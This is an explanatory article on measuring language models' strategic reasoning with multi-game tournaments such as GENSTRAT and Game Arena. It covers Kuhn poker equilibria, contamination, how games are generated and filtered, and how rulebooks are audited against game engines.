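# Measuring strategic reasoning in language models with tournaments across many games

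## What a multi-game tournament is and what it tries to measure

In a multi-game tournament, language models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini play many different games against one another. Each model reads the rules before it plays, and a statistical method turns the results into ratings. The aim is to measure strategic reasoning, which is roughly the ability to choose well when the outcome also depends on others' choices.

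Two large tournaments of this kind ran in 2026. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues built a program that uses a random seed to generate new two-player card games with betting, and had twelve models play 50 of these games in 40,412 matches. The models are very unlikely to have seen any of the games before. Game Arena, which runs on Google's data-science platform Kaggle, instead uses ten existing games, including chess, checkers, poker and a bargaining game. It stays open, and new models join as companies release them. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Plomecka, Yan and colleagues reported Game Arena results for 39 models over 147,015 episodes, each a complete contest at one game.

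### How a model plays

A language model reads and writes text, so the game has to be presented as text. In GENSTRAT, the rulebook serves as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. A program called the engine then runs the game, including shuffling and dealing. When a player has to make a decision, the engine sends that player a message with the current phase of the game, the player's own cards, both stacks of chips, the pot, and any events the rules allow the player to see. The message ends with a menu of legal actions. At one point in one of the games, for example, the player can either pass or peek at a card in the opponent's hand, with a 50% risk of paying a chip for peeking.

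The model works out its move and gives it in JSON, a structured text format with a labelled field for the action. The engine reads the reply, updates the game and prompts the next player. When the match ends, it records what each side won or lost. If the engine cannot parse a reply, even after trying to fix small formatting errors, it plays a random legal action for the model. Shadarevian and colleagues report that this happened on 0.33% of moves in the worst case. Each match is a single deal, from the shuffle to the settlement of the pot. A model keeps no memory between deals and has no information about who its opponent is.

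### Kuhn poker

Most of the game theory behind these tournaments fits into a game with three cards and one bet. The mathematician Harold Kuhn worked it out completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Alice and Bob each put one chip into the pot and draw one card, and nobody sees the third. Alice moves first. Play can then take five courses:

| Alice | Bob | Alice again | Result |
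|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | pass | Bob wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bet | pass | | Alice wins 1 chip |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 chips |

A bet is one chip. In poker terms, answering a bet with a bet is calling, and answering it with a pass is folding.

The game is zero-sum because Bob loses every chip that Alice wins. It also has imperfect information, since neither player can see the full state of the game, as both can in chess. Suppose Alice holds the Queen and passes, and Bob bets. Bob may have the Jack or the King. Alice knows only her own card and the moves so far, which together make up her information state. She has six information states in the whole game (three cards, with two points at which she may have to decide), and Bob also has six. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of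 each action in each information state. Six numbers are enough to specify a policy for Bob.

Some actions are bad against any opponent. A player who holds the Jack, the worst card in the deck, and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so calling has a regret of one chip. Regret is the difference between the best available payoff and the payoff of the chosen action. Other choices depend on the opponent. If Bob bets with the Jack, he is bluffing, which helps him only if Alice sometimes folds a Queen.

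Suppose Bob always bets his King after a pass, and bets his Jack with probability b. When Alice holds the Queen and sees a bet, folding costs her 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so it averages (2b − 2)/(1 + b). Calling and folding are equally good when b is 1/3. She should always fold if Bob bluffs less often than that, and always call if he bluffs more often. A similar calculation for Alice's Jack shows that Bob should call with the Queen one time in three. These two probabilities, along with the obvious moves, make up Bob's half of the equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

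Alice has more freedom. Kuhn found a family of equilibrium policies for her, which Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (2005), describe with a single number g between 0 and 1. She bets her King at the first move with probability g, bluffs with the Jack with probability g/3, and calls with the Queen with probability (1 + g)/3. Whatever g she picks, she loses 1/18 of a chip per deal on average. Moving first is a disadvantage, so two perfect players would break even only if they swapped seats. This is one reason tournaments make models play both seats.

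Suppose Bob is timid and never bluffs, but otherwise keeps to his equilibrium policy. Alice's best response, the policy that earns the most against him, is to fold every Queen when he bets and to open with a bet on every King. She loses 1 chip with the Jack, breaks even on average with the Queen, and wins an average of 7/6 with the King, for an average profit of 1/18 per deal. Any of her equilibrium policies would still lose an average of 1/18. Equilibrium play is safe, but it does not profit from a mistake like Bob's. To do that, a player has to know or guess how the opponent plays.

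Finding out how an opponent plays takes time. Hoehn and colleagues set two learning programs against opponents with fixed policies in this same tiny game. In the match they plotted, the faster program needed about 200 hands to come close to the best possible rate of winning, and the slower one had not done so after 900. A GENSTRAT match lasts only one deal, which gives a model almost no chance to learn how its opponent plays, so it mostly tests how well the model plays against an opponent it knows nothing about.

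### What counts as strategic reasoning

Researchers use the term "strategic reasoning" loosely. *GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as pursuing a goal while others pursue theirs, when their interests may diverge and their incentives may be partly unknown. It divides strategic reasoning into abstract strategy, dealing with chance, hidden information, communication, social deduction (working out who is lying about their role) and cooperation. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts games by whether they call for board strategy, bidding, collaboration, bluffing or mathematics. Game Arena uses its own list, which ranges from search and planning to language.

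The lists overlap but differ in how they treat language. Duan and colleagues worried that a model could get through a role-playing game on fluent language without concrete reasoning ability, so they preferred games with strict rules and no role-playing. Plomecka and colleagues treat language as one of the abilities a suite should cover, and their ten games include Word Association, in which one teammate knows which words are which and gives clues to the other, who has to guess. Giving good clues raises a model's rating in Game Arena but not in GENSTRAT, where players don't talk, so two ratings of "strategic" skill can differ without either being wrong.

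Matches between models cost more to run than a fixed set of problems, but they need no answer key, which large games lack. Shadarevian and colleagues computed exact equilibria for 27 of their 50 games, but the hardest games, where the models differ most, were too big for that. Matches also get harder as models improve, because the opponents improve too. A fixed test eventually saturates, meaning the best models all score so well that it no longer separates them. A fixed opponent can also be too strong to separate models. When Duan and colleagues pitted language models against a conventional search program in games like tic-tac-toe and Connect-4, the models nearly always lost, so the results were little help in ranking them.

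The drawback is that the ratings are relative. A tournament would still produce a ranking if every player were poor, and adding or removing competitors can change the ratings. Comparison with perfect play is therefore very valuable in games where someone can compute it.

Several games are necessary because skill at one does not carry over evenly to others. In the first Game Arena release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247.0 and 243.3. But head to head, Opus 5 won the series in every classic board game except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 to 82. Testing them on only checkers or only poker would have wrongly suggested that one model was clearly stronger overall.

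### What a win shows

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. In these tournaments, a model might win through strategy, recall, careful reading or correct formatting, and wins are recorded the same way in each case.

A model may play a game well from recall rather than reasoning. The solution of Kuhn poker has been in print since 1950 and is easy to find online, so a model that bluffs with the Jack a third of the time may simply remember the number. This problem is called contamination, which means that a test's content, or something closely related to it, is in the model's training data. Chess has the same problem on a far larger scale, with centuries of recorded games and commentary.

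A model can't rely on a remembered solution to a new game, but its results depend more on how well it reads the rules. In one GENSTRAT game, the deck runs from ten to King, and the player with the higher card total at the end wins. A line near the bottom of the rulebook subtracts three points for every King, so a King counts for 10, the same as a ten, and the Queen is the best single card. A model that misses that line will bet heavily on bad hands and lose chips. Its rating will fall, even though its betting strategy may otherwise be sound.

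Formatting errors hurt a model's results because the engine replaces an unreadable reply with a random action. Suppose a model in Kuhn poker holds the Jack, faces a bet and correctly decides to fold, but garbles its reply. The engine then picks between fold and call at random, and the model loses an extra half a chip on average. These errors hardly matter in GENSTRAT, where they affect 0.33% of moves, but they could matter a good deal in a test with a stricter parser or weaker models.

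It is not necessarily a fault if the test also measures whether a model can read the rules and answer in the required form, since someone who wants to use it in a market or a negotiation needs it to do both. Recall is also hard to separate from strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues say that new games prevent models from relying on a memorized solution but still let them transfer general strategic knowledge, which is what the researchers want to measure. A model that knows from poker books that one should sometimes bluff with the worst hand, and applies this to a game nobody has written about, is using strategy on any reasonable view, while a model that recites the memorized answer "one third" is not. Plenty of play falls somewhere between the two, and separating them takes more than a rating. It requires further experiments, such as changing the rules, testing comprehension separately or moving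 the models to other games.

### From Metagame to language models

Barney Pell, then at the University of Cambridge, raised this worry about game-playing programs in the early 1990s. He complained that contests between them no longer taught anyone much about intelligence, because a chess program won by using analysis of chess that people had built into it. *METAGAME* (1992) makes the point with a thought experiment. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program that plays it against strong opponents, and earns money for every win. If the game turned out to be chess, other researchers could recommend the latest version of Deep Thought, the leading chess machine of the day. They could offer little advice about an unfamiliar game, and the researcher would have to work out alone how to play it well.

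Pell's remedy was to hide the games until the contest began. A publicly available program would generate them from a known class, the competing programs would receive only the rules, and the winner would be whichever won the most contests across all the games. Pell suggested 24 hours for analysis beforehand, 20 minutes per game and 3 minutes between games for reflection. He preferred a generator that every entrant could inspect to having people invent the games. It would be easier to check that human-made games were worth playing, but programmers would try to guess their designers' tastes. He built a generator for chess-like games with the same rules for both sides, a class that includes chess, checkers, shogi and noughts and crosses. Pell wrote in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993) that good play under these conditions is evidence that the program, not its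 designer, did the analysis.

The idea became a regular event in 2005, when the International General Game Playing Competition began. Its entrants also had to play unfamiliar games given only the rules. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) credits the event with reviving interest in general methods after decades of specialized champions. The rules were written in a formal logical language that a program could process directly. A language model gets its rules in English prose, which it can misread, so careful reading is a much larger part of the test than it was for Pell's programs. A model that plays well may also be relying on analysis from books and forum posts in its training data, much as a specialized program relies on its programmer's analysis.

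The first broad tests of this kind for language models appeared in 2024. GTBench used ten well-known games, including Kuhn poker, and ran 50 matches per pairing, with each player moving first in half of them. Models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, were not competitive against a search program in board games without hidden information or chance, but they were competitive in games with either. Luck may partly explain the second result, since it narrows the gap between any two players.

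GameBench did more to avoid contamination. Costarelli and colleagues picked nine games for which they knew of no published strategy guide or dedicated strategy forum, including *Santorini*, *Hive* and *Sea Battle*. On their overall scale, GPT-4 scored −0.89, below a player that moved at random (−0.50) and far below a human baseline (1.76) that was based on few matches. They attributed most of GPT-4's poor result to *Sea Battle*, though their tables show it did even worse in *Air, Land, Sea*, where its average score was zero. When they prompted the same model to reason step by step before moving, its score rose to 0.16, which moved it from last place to second, behind only the human baseline. Such a large change from prompting alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first score measured GPT-4's strategic ability.

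A model may still rely on recall even when the games are obscure. When asked, GPT-4 could already describe the games and their rules, and Costarelli and colleagues could not tell whether its training had also covered advice on how to win. They proposed giving the model a strategy guide and measuring how much it improves, since a guide should help less if the model was already trained on similar advice.

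The earlier scores are now out of date. On the 27 GENSTRAT games with a known equilibrium, the five frontier models broke even against perfect play, averaging −0.004 chips per deal. Like Pell, GENSTRAT addresses the problem of recall with a generator that can always produce another game. Game Arena still uses chess and poker, where any model has already learned from a large body of human analysis.

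## Choosing or generating the games

A tournament can use famous games such as chess, obscure published games, games written by a language model, or games from a parameterised generator, a program whose settings control what kind of game it produces. These sources differ in how well they resist contamination and saturation, how closely organisers can control difficulty, and how much they cost.

| Source | Contamination | Saturation | Control over difficulty | Cost of one more game |
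|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous games | High, since analysis is all over the web | Solved games have a ceiling | Little, beyond board size and choice of opponent | Low, since the rules already exist |
| Obscure published games | Lower, but grows as people write about them | Fixed set, slow to replace | Little | Someone has to find the game and program it |
| Games written by a language model | Low for the exact game, which may still resemble a known one | A better author can write harder games | Indirect, through prompts and opponents | About $9 in model fees per usable game |
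| Games from a generator | Low for the exact game, but all games are related | Higher settings give harder games | Direct | Almost nothing, once the generator works |

### Famous and obscure games

Plomecka and colleagues chose ten established games for Game Arena. In two of them, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another.

| Game | What the players do | Known solution |
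|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate the king | Only for endgames with up to seven pieces |
| Checkers | Capture or block all enemy pieces | Yes, a draw |
| Four in a Row | Drop tokens into columns to line up four | Yes, the first player wins |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines between dots to close boxes | Some small boards |
| Lines of Action | Bring all one's pieces into one connected group | Up to 6×6, but the arena uses 8×8 |
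| Poker | Bet on hidden cards over 100 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em | No |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones | No |
| Bargaining | Divide books, hats and basketballs whose value to the other side is unknown | No |
| Word Association | Give and interpret one-word clues, as in *Codenames* | Not applicable |
| Coin Game | Collect the coins a teammate prefers, without talking | Not applicable |

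Famous games take little work to adopt but can be expensive to run. Game Arena's matches cost $1.44 million in fees to model providers, and poker accounted for 72.5% of that because each episode is so long.

Contamination is the main weakness of known games. Random starting positions help only a little, because good strategy for a known game stays the same from one instance to the next. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) makes this argument and also reports a search for game benchmarks in public training data. The search found *Zork* and other text adventures in C4, a large collection of web text. It also found traces of TextWorld's entire code repository in The Stack, a collection of code. TextWorld generates text adventures, so even a test that generates new instances can leak into training data.

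Solved games also can't separate players who play them perfectly. Two perfect players of Four in a Row would each win whenever they moved first, so they would split any pair of games with the seats swapped. Language models have not reached that point. The top two models in Four in a Row are more than 80 Elo points apart, so the better one should score about 61% against the other, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. In checkers, the top three models' intervals overlap.

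Using obscure games, as GameBench does, reduces contamination but does not eliminate it. It also becomes less effective over time, because a benchmark draws attention to its games and people may publish code and advice for them. Replacing a game means finding another good one that few people have written about, then programming it and checking the program.

### Public rules and private cards

Alrashed and colleagues tried to make replacement easy. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, is a new trading card game in the style of *Magic: The Gathering*. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero, using champions that stay on the table and attack, spells that work once, and tricks that take effect under certain conditions. The engine is public, but the 30 cards in the official test are private. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the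 engine. Other developers can practise with a separate, open set of cards.

The private cards are only partly secret, because a model has to read their descriptions to play, and commercial models run on their makers' servers, so those companies receive the text. Swapping the cards can also change the difficulty. Against the same setting of the computer opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and about 19% with the open ones. A gap like this suggests that someone would have to calibrate new cards before comparing scores over time, although Alrashed and colleagues say that a refresh keeps scores comparable.

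The opponent determines the difficulty. For each legal move, it simulates k games to the end with random play, then chooses the move that won most often. The average win rate of 17 models fell from 35.8% at k = 1 to 2.5% at k = 1,000. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 Mini, which are now old, so current models probably have less room to improve. A larger k gives a better estimate of how a move would do if everyone played randomly afterwards, but the move with the best estimate may not be the best move. The opponent's strength must therefore level off as k grows, and a sufficiently good player could beat it at any k.

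### Games written by a language model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent the games for their benchmark, gg-bench. They asked OpenAI's o1 for 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games that could run in a text console. The same model then wrote a program for each game and a description of the available moves, bringing the total cost to $1,162.

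Many of the games were unusable, so the researchers removed those with huge numbers of possible moves and those whose programs crashed or returned data in the wrong form. They also had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play the games and dropped any that took more than 100 moves or 90 minutes, because games with faulty winning conditions often never ended.

They then trained an artificial player for each remaining game by having it play against itself for a million steps. They saved four versions of the player during training and matched them against one another. If no version beat another more than 80% of the time, they discarded the game. Otherwise, the loser of the most one-sided pairing became the opponent for the language models. This guaranteed that the opponent was beatable, and the winning versions beat it 91% of the time on average. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed every filter.

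The filters also changed the mix of games. Games about choosing and manipulating numbers rose from 20.3% to 36.7% of the total, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the remaining games by hand and found that each program followed its game's rules.

A game can pass these filters and still have a trivial solution. In Isolation, one of the 126 games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They may not claim a square next to one already claimed, and the player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves.

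Each language model played every game 30 times. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. Having written the games may have helped o1, though its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error. These scores are from early 2025, so they do not show how much today's models could still improve on the benchmark.

The researchers expect to deal with saturation by having a better model write harder games. To test the idea, they repeated the process with the weaker GPT-4o writing the games. Only 10 of its 1,000 games survived, and 8 of those were near-copies of tic-tac-toe. A better model writes more usable and more varied games, but the comparison didn't test whether they are harder to play. The researchers can also choose stronger opponents or edit the prompts, but they can't directly set how much hidden information or planning a game involves.

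### How GENSTRAT builds a game

Shadarevian and colleagues gave up some of this variety for control. Every game in their benchmark belongs to a family they call generalized betting games, which includes Kuhn poker. Each game has two players, a deck, private hands, chips and a sequence of phases that ends in a fold or a comparison of hands.

The generator begins with the graph of phases, a kind of flowchart for the game. A phase may involve betting, an auction, a choice that both players make at once, or a look at hidden cards. The arrows between phases can have conditions, such as "if either player holds a pair", so a game can branch, skip a phase, or repeat one a limited number of times.

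It then randomly chooses the ranks and suits in the deck, the size of the hands, the order of betting, the conditions on the branches and how hands score at the end. It may also add side bets, or positions, which are roles that give their holder some privilege. The phases consist of ready-made operations such as dealing, wagering, peeking at a hand, stealing a card or swapping one with the opponent. Each operation has its own rule text, and the program assembles the rulebook from these texts.

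A complexity parameter c, between 0 and 1, sets how often the generator draws complicated features. Low values give games close to Kuhn poker, and higher values give more branches and compound phases. If models master even the most complex games, the researchers can raise the generator's size limits.

An integer called the seed determines all the random choices. A computer's random numbers come from a fixed calculation, so anyone with the generator, the seed and the stored settings can rebuild the game exactly. The same seed with different settings gives a different game. In one of the researchers' side experiments, the system served a version built with default settings instead of the benchmark game for nine seeds, and they had to leave those matches out.

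### Which games the generator keeps

Random combinations often make poor games. The program repairs some problems while it builds a game, then plays 2,000 deals with random moves and applies these tests:

| Test | The program rejects a game if |
|---|---|
| Length of play | players make more than ten moves each on average |
| Seat balance | one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner |
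| Conditions | more than 40% of them hold less than 15% or more than 85% of the time |
| Rare phases | more than 20% of phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals |
| Dead branches | a check of the rules finds a branch that can never occur |

Shadarevian and colleagues tried 12,351 seeds and kept 2,000 games, or about one in six. They later chose the 50 tournament games from this pool to be as varied as possible.

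Random play makes these tests fast and keeps language models out of the selection, but it only roughly shows how a game works between good players. In Kuhn poker, for example, if both players choose every action by a coin flip, Alice wins 9 deals in 16 and gains an eighth of a chip per deal on average. With perfect play, she loses an eighteenth of a chip per deal on average. Kuhn poker would easily pass the seat test, even though random play favours the wrong player, because the test only catches large imbalances. The tournament deals with the rest by making models play both seats.

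No test checks whether skill matters, either. In one of the 50 games, seed 4426, the twelve models' estimated strengths are within half a chip of each other. In seed 1406, they span nearly eight chips. Larger stakes may explain some of the difference, but a game in which every model breaks even adds little to a ranking.

### A sample game

Seed 4643 is one of the more complex of the 50 games. The deck has eight cards: the ten, Jack, Queen and King of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards, which leaves two cards in the deck.

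A player dealt certain hands starts with a secret position, which lets them see one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets one if her cards are all clubs or all hearts, which happens in one deal in seven. Bob gets one if he has at least two clubs or three hearts, which happens in four deals in seven.

In the first round of betting, either player may bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, and the other must call or fold. If a player calls a bet of four chips or more, both have three or fewer left and the betting ends. Otherwise there is a second round, with bets of one chip. Before it starts, each player may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both then draw a card, and whoever has more chips gets a free peek.

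These peeks are almost worthless. Once both players have drawn, they hold all eight cards between them, so each can work out the other's four from their own. Nobody makes a betting decision between the optional peek and the draw, so a player who peeks risks a chip for information they will get from the draw anyway. A model that counts the cards will find this problem, but the acceptance tests can't detect it.

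After the betting, if either player holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Their choices determine who pays whom one or two chips, and sometimes let a player draw another card. If Alice holds a King, each player may then swap a random card with the other. Finally, the players add up their cards, with three extra points for a pair of Jacks and three points off for each King, and the higher total wins the pot.

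The size of the first bet therefore changes the rest of the game. If the second round takes place, the deck is empty when the players choose between Press, Hold and Bluff. Nobody can draw, and Bob can make sure of winning a chip by choosing Press, provided Alice has one left. If a large bet ended the betting early, the deck still has two cards, and an extra card is decisive. The worst possible four-card hand scores 40, while the best three-card hand scores 37. This table shows who draws:

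| | Bob presses | Bob holds | Bob bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | Bob | nobody | Alice |
| Alice holds | Alice | nobody | nobody |
| Alice bluffs | Bob | Alice | Bob |

When the table gives a player a card, that player wins a pot of at least 14 chips, whatever the original hands were. A player considering a large opening bet has to account for this guessing game as well as the cards, so seed 4643 rewards planning ahead. A generated game can also contain features that look important but do nothing. The hidden-card inspection after the betting, for instance, depends on the pot holding more than three chips, which is always true because the players have already put in six.

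### New games from a single family

The main objection to GENSTRAT's approach is that its generator produces only one family of games. The games can differ in their decks, phases and scoring, but all are short two-player, zero-sum card games with betting. Generating a thousand more would not test cooperation, alliances among several players, or learning about an opponent over many deals. Game Arena has only ten games, but they include negotiation, teamwork and board play. A high rating on GENSTRAT's games is therefore good evidence of skill at new games of that type, but weaker evidence of strategic skill in general. Shadarevian and colleagues partly answered the objection by building six games outside the family, on which the models ranked in a similar order.

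Because the games share a family, a developer with access to the generator could also prepare a model by training it on thousands of generated games. Fresh seeds would still make the tournament's games new to the model, but it would already be familiar with their operations, typical phases and scoring rules.

Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on just 2,000 examples of expert play by their computer opponent, mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate at k = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. They call this contamination and warn that public strategies inflate scores in the same way. But the model may have learned to play better rather than memorised moves, since people also improve at games by studying good play. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one model.

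Practice on similar games matters if the score is meant to compare models' general strategic ability, because one developer may have trained on such games while another did not. It may not matter to someone who only wants to know how well a model will play betting games. New seeds rule out a memorised solution to the particular game, but they don't rule out knowledge carried over from poker, game theory or earlier games from the same generator.

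Generated games protect against memorised solutions only until the games become public. Shadarevian and colleagues printed the full rulebook of seed 4643 in their paper, so future models may train on it and on other people's analysis of it. A later tournament would have to draw new seeds to keep this protection.

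## Writing the rulebooks and checking them against the engine

A language model playing a new game knows nothing about it beyond the rulebook. If the engine enforces a different rule, even a model that reasons well will plan for the wrong game. The rulebook and the engine therefore have to match in every game, but people can't check them all by hand when a generator produces thousands of games.

### Assembling the text from code

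Shadarevian and colleagues store rule text alongside the code for each ready-made operation, or module. To write a rulebook, the generator follows the game's graph of phases and joins the modules' texts, filling in names and numbers. A condition on one of the graph's arrows becomes a clause starting with "if".

The rulebook for seed 4643, the eight-card game from the previous section, includes the line "Alice antes 3 chips (moved from Alice's chip stack into the pot)". Another line begins "If Alice holds Sentinel: Alice peeks at 1 card in Bob's hand". Sentinel is one of the game's secret positions, so this line combines a condition from the graph with the peeking module's sentence. Where a sub-phase ends, the words "Play returns to Betting Phase" send the reader back to the larger phase.

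The result is thorough but tedious. The peeking sentence appears eight times in this rulebook, with different names and conditions. The rulebook also explains how the engine handles errors. The engine reduces a bet that is too high to the maximum and replaces an unreadable one with a random legal amount. The 50 rulebooks range from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters, long enough for length itself to affect how well a model plays.

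Board-game researchers used the same idea earlier. In Ludii, a system for playing and analysing board games, each keyword in a game's formal description links directly to the code that runs it, as *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) explains. *Automatic Generation of Board Game Manuals* (2021) describes a program that translates these descriptions into English. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), templates produce stiff text from the game's code, and GPT-4 then rewrites it in simple language. The result is easier to read, but the language model may change a rule in the process. GENSTRAT gives players the template text without this rewriting.

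Sentences that are correct on their own can contradict each other when a program combines them. A general passage in the rulebook of seed 4643 lists "position holdings" among the facts that are always public, but the entry for each position includes the sentence "The identity of the holder is hidden from other players." Other lines make clear that the holder is hidden. But a model playing Alice that relied on the general passage would expect an announcement whenever Bob received a position at the start. If there were none, it would conclude that he had exactly one club, which would be wrong in four deals out of seven.

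### When a language model writes both

When a language model writes both a game's rulebook and its program, as OpenAI's o1 did for gg-bench, nothing guarantees that the two agree. If the model misreads a rule while writing the program, the program enforces the wrong rule on players. Tests that reject crashes and endless matches won't catch this, because a game with the wrong rule can still finish without crashing.

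*Mage* (2026) had four small open models write code for game scenes directly from descriptions. On average, 43% of the scenes ran, but none of those contained the labelled gameplay elements in the reference designs. *Boardwalk* (2025) tested how well models could program known board games from their rules, and four games accounted for 64% of all errors. Testing on a few easy games can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

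The ten gg-bench programs that Verma and colleagues checked by hand all followed their rulebooks, but that is weak evidence about the other 116. If a quarter of the 126 games had faulty programs, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. They did find some shortcuts. In *Divide and Conquer*, players divide a shared number by its prime factors, but the program only lists primes up to 50, so it could fail if the number were very large. Players learn about the list from the description of the moves.

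Whether a mismatch between the rulebook and the program matters depends on which one the players use. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote programs for 360 games from rules on Wikipedia, and search algorithms then played them. A search algorithm works with the program, so the test is still fair if the program gets a traditional game slightly wrong. A language model that had only the Wikipedia text would be following different rules from the ones the program enforces.

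Shadarevian and colleagues used language-model agents to develop parts of GENSTRAT's generator, and a module's sentence can also misdescribe its code. But the peeking module needs only one check, however many games use it, so the work grows with the number of modules rather than the number of games. However, an error in a module's sentence appears in the rulebook of every game that contains the module.

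### What was wrong with the 50 rulebooks

Shadarevian and colleagues used eight language-model auditors to help compare all 50 rulebooks with the engine, and found defects in 34 of the rulebooks. Later checks found a few more problems.

| Kind of defect | Problem | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An auction prize swaps a random card, but the text doesn't mention that it is random | 14 games |
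| Omission | An auction prize shows the winner a random card, with the same gap in the text | 12 games |
| Omission | A bonus prize cannot exceed the losing bidder's stack | 9 games |
| Omission | A forced discard takes the card the player received first | 9 games |
| Omission | A forced play takes the card the player received first | 3 games |
| Misstatement | Hidden costs supposedly come due at the end of the game, but the engine deducts them at once | 12 games |
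| Misstatement | The discard pile is supposedly face-up, but only the player who discards learns the card | Found later |
| Undefined term | "Top card" has no definition | Found later |
| Engine bug | The program itself was at fault | About 1% of matches |

The omissions affect 32 rulebooks and the hidden-cost error affects 12, so ten rulebooks have both.

An omission from the rulebook can change what a sensible player does. Suppose the winner of an auction gets to swap a card with the opponent, but the rulebook omits how the winner's card is chosen. The higher total wins the game, the player holds a 2, a 6 and a 10, and the opponent's cards average 6. If the player can choose which card to give away, the swap adds four points to their total on average. If the engine picks at random, the swap adds nothing on average, and a model that assumes it can choose will bid too much.

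Models often fill such gaps without mentioning them. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested whether models could work out the next state of a game from its formal rules. In one game, *farmers*, players lose the goods they hold when they buy or grow something else, because the description mistakenly omits the rules that would preserve them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash assumed players kept their goods, as common sense suggests, and so got the next state wrong. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the missing rules.

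A complete rulebook could also be harder to follow than one that leaves out a few obvious points. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models can often guess requirements missing from a prompt, though inconsistently, and that putting all the requirements into one prompt made performance worse.

The hidden-cost error affects games in which a player can secretly choose an action that costs a chip. The engine takes the chip immediately, so the opponent sees the player's stack shrink. A player who believes that the payment comes at the end will wrongly expect the choice to stay hidden. The same faulty sentence appears in all 12 games, so the researchers had to correct it only once.

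Shadarevian and colleagues had already fixed two other bugs. One garbled the rulebooks in one session of the tournament in April, and the other sometimes replaced a model's legal move with a random one. They replayed 45 affected matches and excluded 21 others. They could not replay another 58, so they kept them as they were. Leaving out the paired deals that contain these 58 matches changes no rating by more than about 0.01 chips per game.

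### Checking claims and replaying matches

The auditors checked every rulebook against the engine but missed the bug that affected about 1% of matches. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports a similar weakness in review by language models. Researchers planted structural faults in sets of rules, and simple programs found all of them. When a set of 64 rules contained one that could never apply, language models found it only two or three times out of ten.

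GENSTRAT now has a program that looks for 19 kinds of inconsistency between a rulebook and its engine. To test a claim that each player puts in 3 chips at the start, for example, the program can run the game and count the pot. On the corrected rulebooks, it verified 2,927 claims in more than 220,000 checks without a failure. This is good evidence that the rulebooks' statements are true, but a check that starts from written claims is less suited to finding rules the rulebooks leave out.

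Another program replays recorded matches. The shuffles and coin flips come from a seed, so the same moves should always lead to the same events and result. The engine reproduced 1,540 matches exactly. Replays can reveal that a change to the code has altered a game, or that a record is wrong. But if the engine implements a rule differently from the rulebook, it will repeat the error in the replay, so this check won't catch it.

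### Rebuilding a game from its rulebook

To find such mismatches, Shadarevian and colleagues give a second language model only the rulebook and have it program the game from scratch. They compare the rebuilt game with the engine. If the two behave differently, the rulebook is unclear or wrong, the engine has a bug, or the second model has made a mistake. A person replays the disputed situation and decides which.

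They tested the method on ten games by deliberately changing the rules in the engine, using both the original and the corrected rulebooks:

| Change | Effect on play | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a legal action | Harmful | 20 of 20 |
| Charge a cost one step late | Harmful | 20 of 20 |
| Delay the update of the opponent's visible chips | Harmful | 20 of 20 |
| Discard the newest card instead of the oldest | Harmful | 6 of 8 |
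| Reword the text | None | None |
| Split a simultaneous step into two | None | None |

The rebuild caught 66 of the 68 harmful cases. Both misses involved the order of discards, which some of the original rulebooks left out, and a text that omits a rule can't reveal a change to it. The test covered only four kinds of change, some of them close to defects the researchers already knew about, so other kinds of mistake may be harder to catch.

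There were no false alarms in this test, and the rebuilt games also matched the unaltered engine in 680 plays. But when Shadarevian and colleagues applied the method to all 50 games, it raised 82 flags, most of which came from errors in the rebuilt games. Others repeated known problems, and two revealed the discard-pile and "top card" defects. The method is useful for deciding what to check, but a person still has to do the checking.

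Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, also had a model turn written rules into a program, which a planning algorithm then used to choose moves. They gave the model records of play as well as the rules. The records can supply details that the rules leave out, which is useful if the aim is to play well but would spoil GENSTRAT's check, in which the second model is supposed to fail if the text is incomplete.

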